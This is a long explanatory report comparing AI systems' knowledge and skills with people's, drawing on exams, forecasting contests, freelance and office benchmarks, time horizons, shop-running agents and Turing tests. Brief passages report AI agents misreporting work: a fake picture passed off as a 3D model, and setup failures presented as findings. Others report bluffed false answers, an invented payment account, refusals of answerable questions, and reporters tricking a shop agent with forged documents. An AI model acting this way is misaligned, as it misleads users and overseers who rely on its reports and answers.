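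Adding facts to a model's weights one at a time is hard. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained two small models on twenty facts in sequence and tested whether they could still use the earlier ones after learning later ones. A model can easily recite a fact it has just stored, but has more trouble using it. Training on varied statements of the fact worked better than repeating a single sentence. A chatbot with millions of users would have to learn far more than twenty facts an hour to do what Bostrom imagined.

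A simpler way for copies to pool what they learn is to use a shared file. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback after release while their weights stay frozen. If many copies can read and write the same notes, they already have something like Bostrom's synchronised databases, at least for what can be written down.

Hinton's argument also leaves out a privacy problem. If copies really did pool everything, the system would pass the Hendrycks test of recalling a user's address later in the day, but the copies talking to strangers would have the address too.

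## How much language models know compared with people

Hinton's estimate that chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person is rough, and nobody can count everything a person or a model knows. Exams can give a partial answer by measuring how many subjects a model can answer questions about and, separately, how often it gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The models of late 2026 cover far more subjects than any person, but the one with the most correct answers on a leading test of factual knowledge still makes up an answer more than half the time when it doesn't know.

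### An exam written by a thousand specialists

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another quotes a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on an old tradition of pronunciation. About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer instead of a choice from a list, so guessing rarely helps.

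Contributors put each question to several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these, and the organisers and other experts chose the final set.

HLE is therefore a collection of questions that the models of the time couldn't answer, not a fair sample of what specialists know. Roughly four in five attempts to write such questions failed, so a fair sample would have given much higher scores than the first published ones, which ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. o3-mini answered only the questions without images.

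The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, by October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 68%, on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions. GPT-6 Astra came second with 64%. The company's *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* had earlier shown a best score of 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5, on 2,158 text-only questions from the original exam. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between 55.5% and 68% is not a clean measure of progress.

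The main results of Phan and colleagues cover only AI models, and one person's score would not be very informative anyway. Someone who answered every question in one subject of average size, and none in any other, would score about 1%. A more demanding standard for one copy of a model is the combined score of all the contributors, which would presumably be about 100% because they knew the answers to their own questions. Opus 5.5 scores about 68% on HLE-Diamond, roughly a third short of that standard, though it is unlikely that any one contributor could come close to 68% alone.

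### Experts outside their own field

GPQA, a science test by David Rein and colleagues, shows how narrow human expertise is. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

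Even 34% is flattering, because pure guessing gives 25%. If a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest, the expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% to knowing 53%. Web access helped outsiders surprisingly little, perhaps because people who don't know a field often can't tell what to search for or which results to trust.

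The best language models now get few questions wrong on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in the GPQA test. GPT-4 scored 39%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its main index in September 2026 because it no longer separated the best models.

Artificial Analysis gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but that figure comes from the full question set. Diamond includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so this selection would give experts an almost perfect score. The model's 96.3% shows that one copy can answer nearly all of these questions across three sciences, when most skilled people got them wrong outside their own field, but it is therefore not evidence that the model knows more biology than a biologist.

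A model can also refuse a question it could answer correctly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when refusals counted as failures, and 93.18% when another Anthropic model answered the questions it refused. Fable 5 also refused 9% of the questions on HLE. Such refusals matter to a user who wants an answer, but they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

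### Forecasting as a test of applied knowledge

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a forecasting question because, unlike with an exam question, nobody knows the answer when the question is set. *FutureEval*, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, tests AI systems on questions about science, technology, health, geopolitics and other subjects, so a specialist in any one of these would have an advantage on only some of the questions.

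Forecasts are hard to grade in isolation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. Metaculus therefore uses a peer score, which compares forecasters with each other and, as Longterm Wiki notes, evens out differences in difficulty. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability $p$ to what actually happened, and $n$ other forecasters gave it $q_1, \dots, q_n$. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

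$$S = 100\left(\ln p - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i\right)$$

This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. If one forecaster says 80% and the only other forecaster says 60%, the first gains 29 points when the event happens and loses 69 when it doesn't.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Earlier bots that combined a general model with a news search had ranked much lower. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they came 37th in the summer of 2025, 23rd in the autumn and 33rd in the spring of 2026. There were hundreds of entrants each time, but many people answered only a few questions. Among entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bots were always in the bottom half.

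Luck can decide a contest, so a comparison between teams over many questions is better evidence. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of Metaculus (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. On a yes-or-no question, 0.26 points is the difference between giving the true outcome a probability of 50% and 50.13%. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 61%.

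The tie is between two teams, so it doesn't show how one bot would do against one professional. The result also covers whole systems, so a bot may use news searches as well as the knowledge in its weights. That seems fair here, since professionals look things up too.

Evidence from ForecastBench, a separate test, is weaker than it first appears. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. But on some questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it, though two came close, one of them the superforecasters'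 median forecast. A program that copied the price would therefore do about as well as the superforecasters on these questions without knowing anything about the subject.

### False answers

A reference book with one in five entries invented is much less useful than one with one in five entries blank. Scores such as 68% on HLE don't distinguish invented answers from missing ones, because they give no credit for declining to answer.

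Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* distinguishes false answers from declined ones. It consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of false answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

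When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many false answers as correct ones. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that a slightly later model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. It therefore answered about 40% of all the questions falsely and declined, or only partly answered, about 6%.

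Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, a large improvement in one year on questions that have become slightly harder. The difference between the two figures implies that about 12% of its answers were false, and it declined or partly answered about 9% of the questions. When it didn't get a question right, it still gave a false answer more than half the time, and a user who doesn't already know the answer may not be able to spot these errors.

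Other models guess far less often. Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium setting, had a hallucination rate of 4%, so at most about 4% of its responses to all the questions were false. It must also have known less than Fable 5.2, or at least answered fewer questions. With that hallucination rate, getting more than about 65% of the questions right would have given it one of the top three net scores, all of which belong to Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better choice for checking a drug dose, where a false answer is worse than none, and Fable 5.2 for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does little harm.

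A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion weights. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero.

This leaderboard has no human score. A lawyer who took the test would presumably get most of the software and medical questions wrong or leave them blank, so their accuracy would be much lower than any leading model's. Whether the lawyer would also give fewer false answers depends on how much people bluff. The 2025 study of news-source ratings that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite suggests that people bluffed less than models did at the time.

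Another way to check reliability is to compare stated confidence with accuracy. A forecaster or model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Phan and colleagues asked models for a confidence level with each HLE answer and found that confidence and accuracy typically differed by 73 to 89 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, for example, got 8% of answers right with a gap of 83 points, so its stated confidence must usually have been about 90%.

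HLE exaggerated this problem because its organisers picked questions that models got wrong. The forecasting results suggest that calibration can now be much better, at least in purpose-built systems. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen scores 391 points lower than one who gives it 50%, so the ten bots could not have tied with professionals if they had often made such mistakes.

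### Why training can reward guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. On an exam such as HLE, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

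A penalty changes this. If a false answer costs $c$ points and the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, a model should answer only if its answer has more than a 50% chance of being correct. With $c = 3$, that chance must be above 75%.

Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that an automatic grader marks as correct. If declining to answer earns no more than a mistake, the model learns to guess. Students have the same incentive on a multiple-choice exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but a doctor or plumber who keeps bluffing is likely to lose customers.

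Earlier training, in which a model learns to predict text, also contributes to false answers. Biographies usually state a date of birth and rarely mention that the writer doesn't know it. A model that learns from them will produce a date even for an obscure person, when it may have little basis for choosing the right one. Later training can teach it to decline instead. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 3 Pro Preview suggests that false answers depend partly on what developers choose to reward and are not an unavoidable result of knowing a lot.

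### Stored facts and understanding

An encyclopedia also holds more facts than any person, and nobody thinks it understands them. Critics can say that a language model that answers questions about hummingbird anatomy doesn't understand the facts either. Researchers can test this objection by asking questions whose answers the model cannot simply have stored, or by altering familiar questions and checking whether it still answers correctly.

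AA-Omniscience provides a rough test of the first kind. For its October 2026 update, Artificial Analysis removed all the questions it had previously made public and those that had become too easy, then added new ones. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average. Removing easy questions would lower scores by itself, so it is unlikely that developers had just trained their models on the published questions. The result doesn't show understanding, though, since a new question can still be about an old fact.

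HLE-Diamond offers more direct evidence because half its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. A system that mostly retrieved facts would probably score higher on knowledge. But the two halves may not be equally difficult for people, so these scores don't show that models are generally better at reasoning than at remembering facts.

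The clearest experiment with altered questions, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people should find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual questions right and at least one version right in every family, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families.

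This looks more like occasional errors than memorisation. A model that had memorised one version would fail many of the others, and its score on individual questions would be far below 96%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all four would be right in $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of families, which is not much higher than the actual result. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved looking at pictures, so they are better evidence of poor vision than of poor factual knowledge. The weakest model was much less consistent and got all four versions right in 18.6% of families.

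An adult who can count four mugs in a picture can usually count them again in a slightly different one. People rely on this consistency when they judge what someone understands, and a model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond may still lack it. But the forecasting results suggest that models do more than store facts. No training text contained next month's events, so models must be combining what they know in some useful way, whether or not that amounts to understanding.

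### Knowledge that exams leave out

HLE accepts only questions with short answers that experts agree on, and excludes open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. This suits automatic grading but leaves out much of what people know. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows it, without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. Textbooks contain the parts that someone has put into words, so a model can know every published sign of sepsis and still miss what the nurse notices. It is hard to measure how much the model misses, because anyone writing an exam question about tacit knowledge must first put that knowledge into words.

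People could easily put their local knowledge into words, but they usually don't. Most adults know which stair creaks in their house, which colleague to ask about the broken printer, and which topics to avoid with a relative. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends heavily on such knowledge of particular times and places, and that no central authority could collect it all. One copy of a model knows more chemistry than almost anyone, but less about any given household than the people who live there. All people together have billions of such collections of facts that the model lacks.

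Recent facts are a smaller problem. A model's weights contain nothing about this morning's news, but the model can use a search engine to find facts that somebody has published, as the forecasting bots do. Search doesn't help with a decision that a manager announced in a corridor an hour ago. A new employee picks up such things by being in the building, but a model learns them only if someone types them in, and people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows.

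## How much skilled work AI agents can complete

Most jobs require more than answering questions. An architect who redesigns a bathroom has to interpret the client's brief, draw plans in specialist software, notice mistakes and deliver usable files. Several groups now test AI agents on tasks like this, taken from paid professional work. In November 2026 the best agent did about two fifths of one set of freelance projects at least as well as the freelancers had. Leading models score much higher on some tests of office work, but on another such test they failed every task.

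### Freelance projects

To build the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each sample included the client's brief, any files the client had supplied and the finished product. After adding some digital work from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable samples, they had 240 projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

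The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and work that requires a team or involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. They also left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and most legal work, because it contains personal information. They dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out teamwork and client contact probably makes the test easier for AI, but leaving out writing makes it harder. An RLI score therefore doesn't estimate how much of all remote work AI can do.

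For each result, three judges compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good a response to the brief. In 2025, the judges agreed with each other 94% of the time. They know which work is the professional's because it serves as the reference.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July 2026 results, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the November results.

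| Model or agent | Results from | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In 13 months, the best score rose from 6 of 240 projects to about 99. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about six percentage points either way, so its lead is real. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

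Some of the increase comes from giving the agents more resources. In 2025 a project cost an average of $2.34 in AI fees, and agents that operated a desktop had a default limit of one hour. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the first one's work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. This is a fairer test, since freelancers also have proper software and check their work. But the budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median of $200 for having a person do the work.

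The early failures were often crude. Judges marked 36% of the 2025 results as incomplete and 18% as having corrupted files, and the failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Later failures are harder to spot. In the July test, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

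A score of 100% would mean matching every freelancer in their own speciality. Mazeika and colleagues describe this standard as an aggregate of many people's skills, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use a single educated adult as theirs. No one has published a score for one person attempting all 240 projects, but it would surely be low. If the 23 categories were equally large, a freelancer who could work in only two of them would score at most 9%. Fable 5.2 can therefore probably do a wider range of these projects than almost any individual, although it fails to match the specialist on nearly six in ten.

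### Office tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable picture. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other members of the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which was which.

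At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the tasks. OpenAI reported that this share was 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For comparison, two equally good professionals judged against each other would each score 50% if there were no ties.

GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the RLI (6.3%) both count wins and ties against a professional, so the scoring rule explains little of the difference. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, and come with the relevant material. RLI projects are longer and often require animation, audio or 3D design, and the RLI leaves out the writing projects that would have suited GPT-5.5 best.

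In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to pick occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is uneven. Their benchmark covers 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out which model is best for demanding work, but it measures breadth poorly because it leaves out ordinary work that a broadly capable system ought to be able to do.

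### Time horizons

METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model can work without supervision.

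The procedure begins with skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and attempt most of the tasks themselves. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the task's length for people and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

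$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half. Mineault and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about a fifth of $h$, which makes $\beta$ roughly 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete about 92% of one-hour tasks, 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks.

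The latest time horizon METR has measured is roughly 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes a year earlier, so the horizon doubled about every four months, faster than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the period since 2019. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR (2026) had noted in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. The measure has in effect reached its limit, so it can't show how far the models of late 2026 exceed it.

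The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields in 2025, the horizons were growing at similar rates but had very different lengths. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR expects the range across all economically valuable tasks to be even wider.

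Even within software, an AI's success can vary a lot between tasks that take people about the same time, and a single time horizon doesn't show this. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses 228 of METR's tasks, finds that the time people need is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. It recommends looking at the whole curve rather than one number.

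The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on RLI freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. For example, current models cannot properly transcribe a tune that a skilled musician can transcribe quickly, but they may finish in minutes a piece of digital art that would take a person hours. The time a task takes people is a reasonable measure of its difficulty for models only among tasks of the same kind, so a single time horizon for all work would be misleading.

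METR's contractors also start with no knowledge of the project, which matters because much of a job depends on local knowledge that models lack. METR compares an agent with a two-hour horizon to a new hire or outside contractor, not to a colleague who already knows why the code is written as it is. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take that colleague twenty minutes.

### How partial success becomes failure

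To test whether AI could do its employees' work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but no task was completed to the standard for a human employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of these two, and again none met that standard.

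An agent can earn a high partial score on most tasks but complete few of them. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet 95% of the requirements on average, but it will meet all 20 in only about 36% of attempts, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The other 64% of attempts may still be useful, depending on who receives them. An editor can fix one wrong caption in a minute, but a client who doesn't know which of the 20 things is wrong has to check them all.

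Epoch's result also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which its researchers removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. They now partly automate that work. The RLI omits content writing for a similar reason, and Humanity's Last Exam used questions that models had got wrong. These choices make sense for tracking progress, but they understate the range of AI's abilities, because a list of a person's abilities would include what the person can already do, such as reading and arithmetic.

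| Test | Work | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Freelance projects, many of them visual or audio | Whole project at least as good as the professional's | 41.3%, Fable 5.2 |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Expert graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 |
| METR | Mainly software | Mostly automatic checks | Half of tasks lasting about 16 hours, Mythos Preview |
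| Epoch | Tasks at one research group | Every requirement met | No tasks, though leaders met 65% of requirements |

Little of this spread comes from differences between models. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, but the same model scores 21.3% on the RLI. A bank and an animation studio choosing an assistant could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about how capable the model is.

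### Work that is hard to check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Software can test a computer program or check a proof, so developers can let a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reward the successes automatically. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research plan is worth pursuing or a poster suits the client.

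Much of the evidence fits this account. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks were all automatically scorable, the kind on which training by reward works best. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people assessed their work as a whole. At Epoch, models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code presumably ran as written, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the result.

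Models are also poor judges of other models' work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge that cannot properly operate 3D software won't detect that an attractive picture has no usable 3D model behind it, and an agent that checks its own work has the same problem.

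A test of research judgement shows a similar weakness. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Someone guessing at random would average 50% and would do as well as the best model about 4% of the time. The best of several guessers would do so more often.

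In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test had too few pairs of proposals to show that judgement is getting worse. But although models learned to prove famous conjectures that year, they don't seem to have measurably improved at choosing between research proposals. The right answers are also less certain than in mathematics, because experts disagree about which proposals are good, and a model could in principle disagree with them and be right.

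The RLI is evidence against the stronger claim that AI agents are hardly improving at open-ended work. Most of its projects can't be checked automatically, and judges rely on their own view of what a client would accept. The best score still rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Either skills learned on checkable tasks help somewhat with design work, or developers have found other ways to train for it.

### Running a shop

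Running a business involves weeks of small decisions, other people's money and customers who want a bargain, whereas a freelance project ends when the client receives the files. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent looked for suppliers, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in the company's chat system. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

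Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous items, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers easily talked it into discounts. Most of these mistakes have nothing to do with arithmetic or a lack of business knowledge, and the same model could have explained in a chat why a shop shouldn't sell below cost.

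In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better records of customers and costs. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Anthropic found such procedures more useful than adding a second agent as chief executive, which was also too generous to customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. When The Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom in December 2025, reporters used forged documents and other tricks to persuade the agent to give away its stock, losing hundreds of dollars in the process.

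In April 2026, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna chose the goods, arranged for painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. People at Andon Labs handled the lease and were legally the employer. Luna had much more freedom than Claudius, but it depended on people for everything physical and for anything that required a legal person.

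Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that many copies of a model can run without losing real money. More thinking does not always improve results there. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best at the "high" effort setting, not "max". Simulations are useful for comparing models, but simulated customers are unlikely to be as inventive as real ones, such as reporters in a newsroom.

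### Personal agents, laboratories and errands

Personal agents now do some of the same things for ordinary users. In September 2026 OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request each time. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported that they became available in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Users decide which accounts to connect, so the money and the authority to act come from them.

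These launches show what companies let agents do, but not how often agents do it correctly. The closest evidence comes from tests of computer use. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, and reports that it completes 72.6% of tasks on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark in roughly 40 minutes each. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of a later version of the benchmark. A one-in-ten failure rate is tolerable for draft emails that the user reads before sending, but too high for purchases that nobody checks.

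Laboratory work suits agents better when the result is easy to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using GPT-5 to try to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the equipment could make them, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory prepared them and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%.

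People prepared and loaded the chemicals, helped to improve the laboratory procedure and chose the goal. The agent still did real scientific work, since it decided what to try and learned from the results. But the goal was a single number that a machine could measure thousands of times. A biologist also has to decide which question deserves 36,000 experiments, and that judgement is closer to what the models did badly on in *TASTE*.

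An AI agent without a body can pay people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs such as collecting a parcel or putting up posters. A Wired reporter who offered his services there earned nothing. The jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI start-ups, and one to put up flyers fell through after he had set out to collect them. Luna's painters show that such an arrangement can work when someone manages it properly. In these cases, the agent should get credit for finding, instructing and paying people, but not for the physical skill of the people it hires.

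## How widely and how well AI communicates

Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, was able to hire painters because it could communicate with strangers. One copy of a leading model can now communicate in far more languages than any person speaks. In short typed chats with strangers, models can pass for human and change more minds than champion debaters. The evidence on speech, group conversation and long relationships is much thinner, and people do better in some of it. Nearly all of these tests compare one copy of a model with one person at a time.

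### Languages

The world has about 7,000 living languages. Many people speak two or three, but few speak ten well. Chatbots worked in dozens of languages in 2023, and more specialised systems cover many more. Google Translate reached 243 languages in 2024, and a speech recognition system that Meta released in November 2025 transcribes more than 1,600. A single system can therefore handle far more languages than any one person, but far fewer than all people together.

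The size of that second gap depends on whether one counts languages or speakers. The 243 languages are only about 3% of the total, but they include the first languages of most people alive.

These counts are also a poor measure of quality. Transcribing a language is much easier than conversing in it, and a model learns to converse mainly from text, which is scarce in many languages. Professional translators to compare with a machine, and others to judge the results, are easy to find for English and Spanish, but a language with a few thousand speakers may have none. Quality is therefore hardest to measure in the languages where it is probably worst. A professional translator usually works in only two or three languages, so a machine could cover more languages than any translator without being better in any one of them.

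The world's roughly 300 sign languages are a different kind of gap. They have their own grammar, which uses the hands, the face and the space around the signer at the same time, and none has a widely used written form. A model therefore learns almost nothing about how to sign from billions of pages of web text. A deaf user can type to a chatbot in English, but English is a second language for many deaf people.

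### Passing for human in a typed chat

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simplified version, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Judges decided that GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and that real people were human 67% of the time. Turing's own version is harder because the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to pick the person, so the machine has to seem more human than the person does.

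In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the harder version of the test with two groups, psychology undergraduates and people recruited online. The judge saw two chats side by side and had five minutes to question both partners. Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot an obvious machine.

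The 2026 journal version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds an experiment with 15-minute chats. The table gives the share of games in which the judge mistook the AI for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online group, 5 min | Online group, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
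| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

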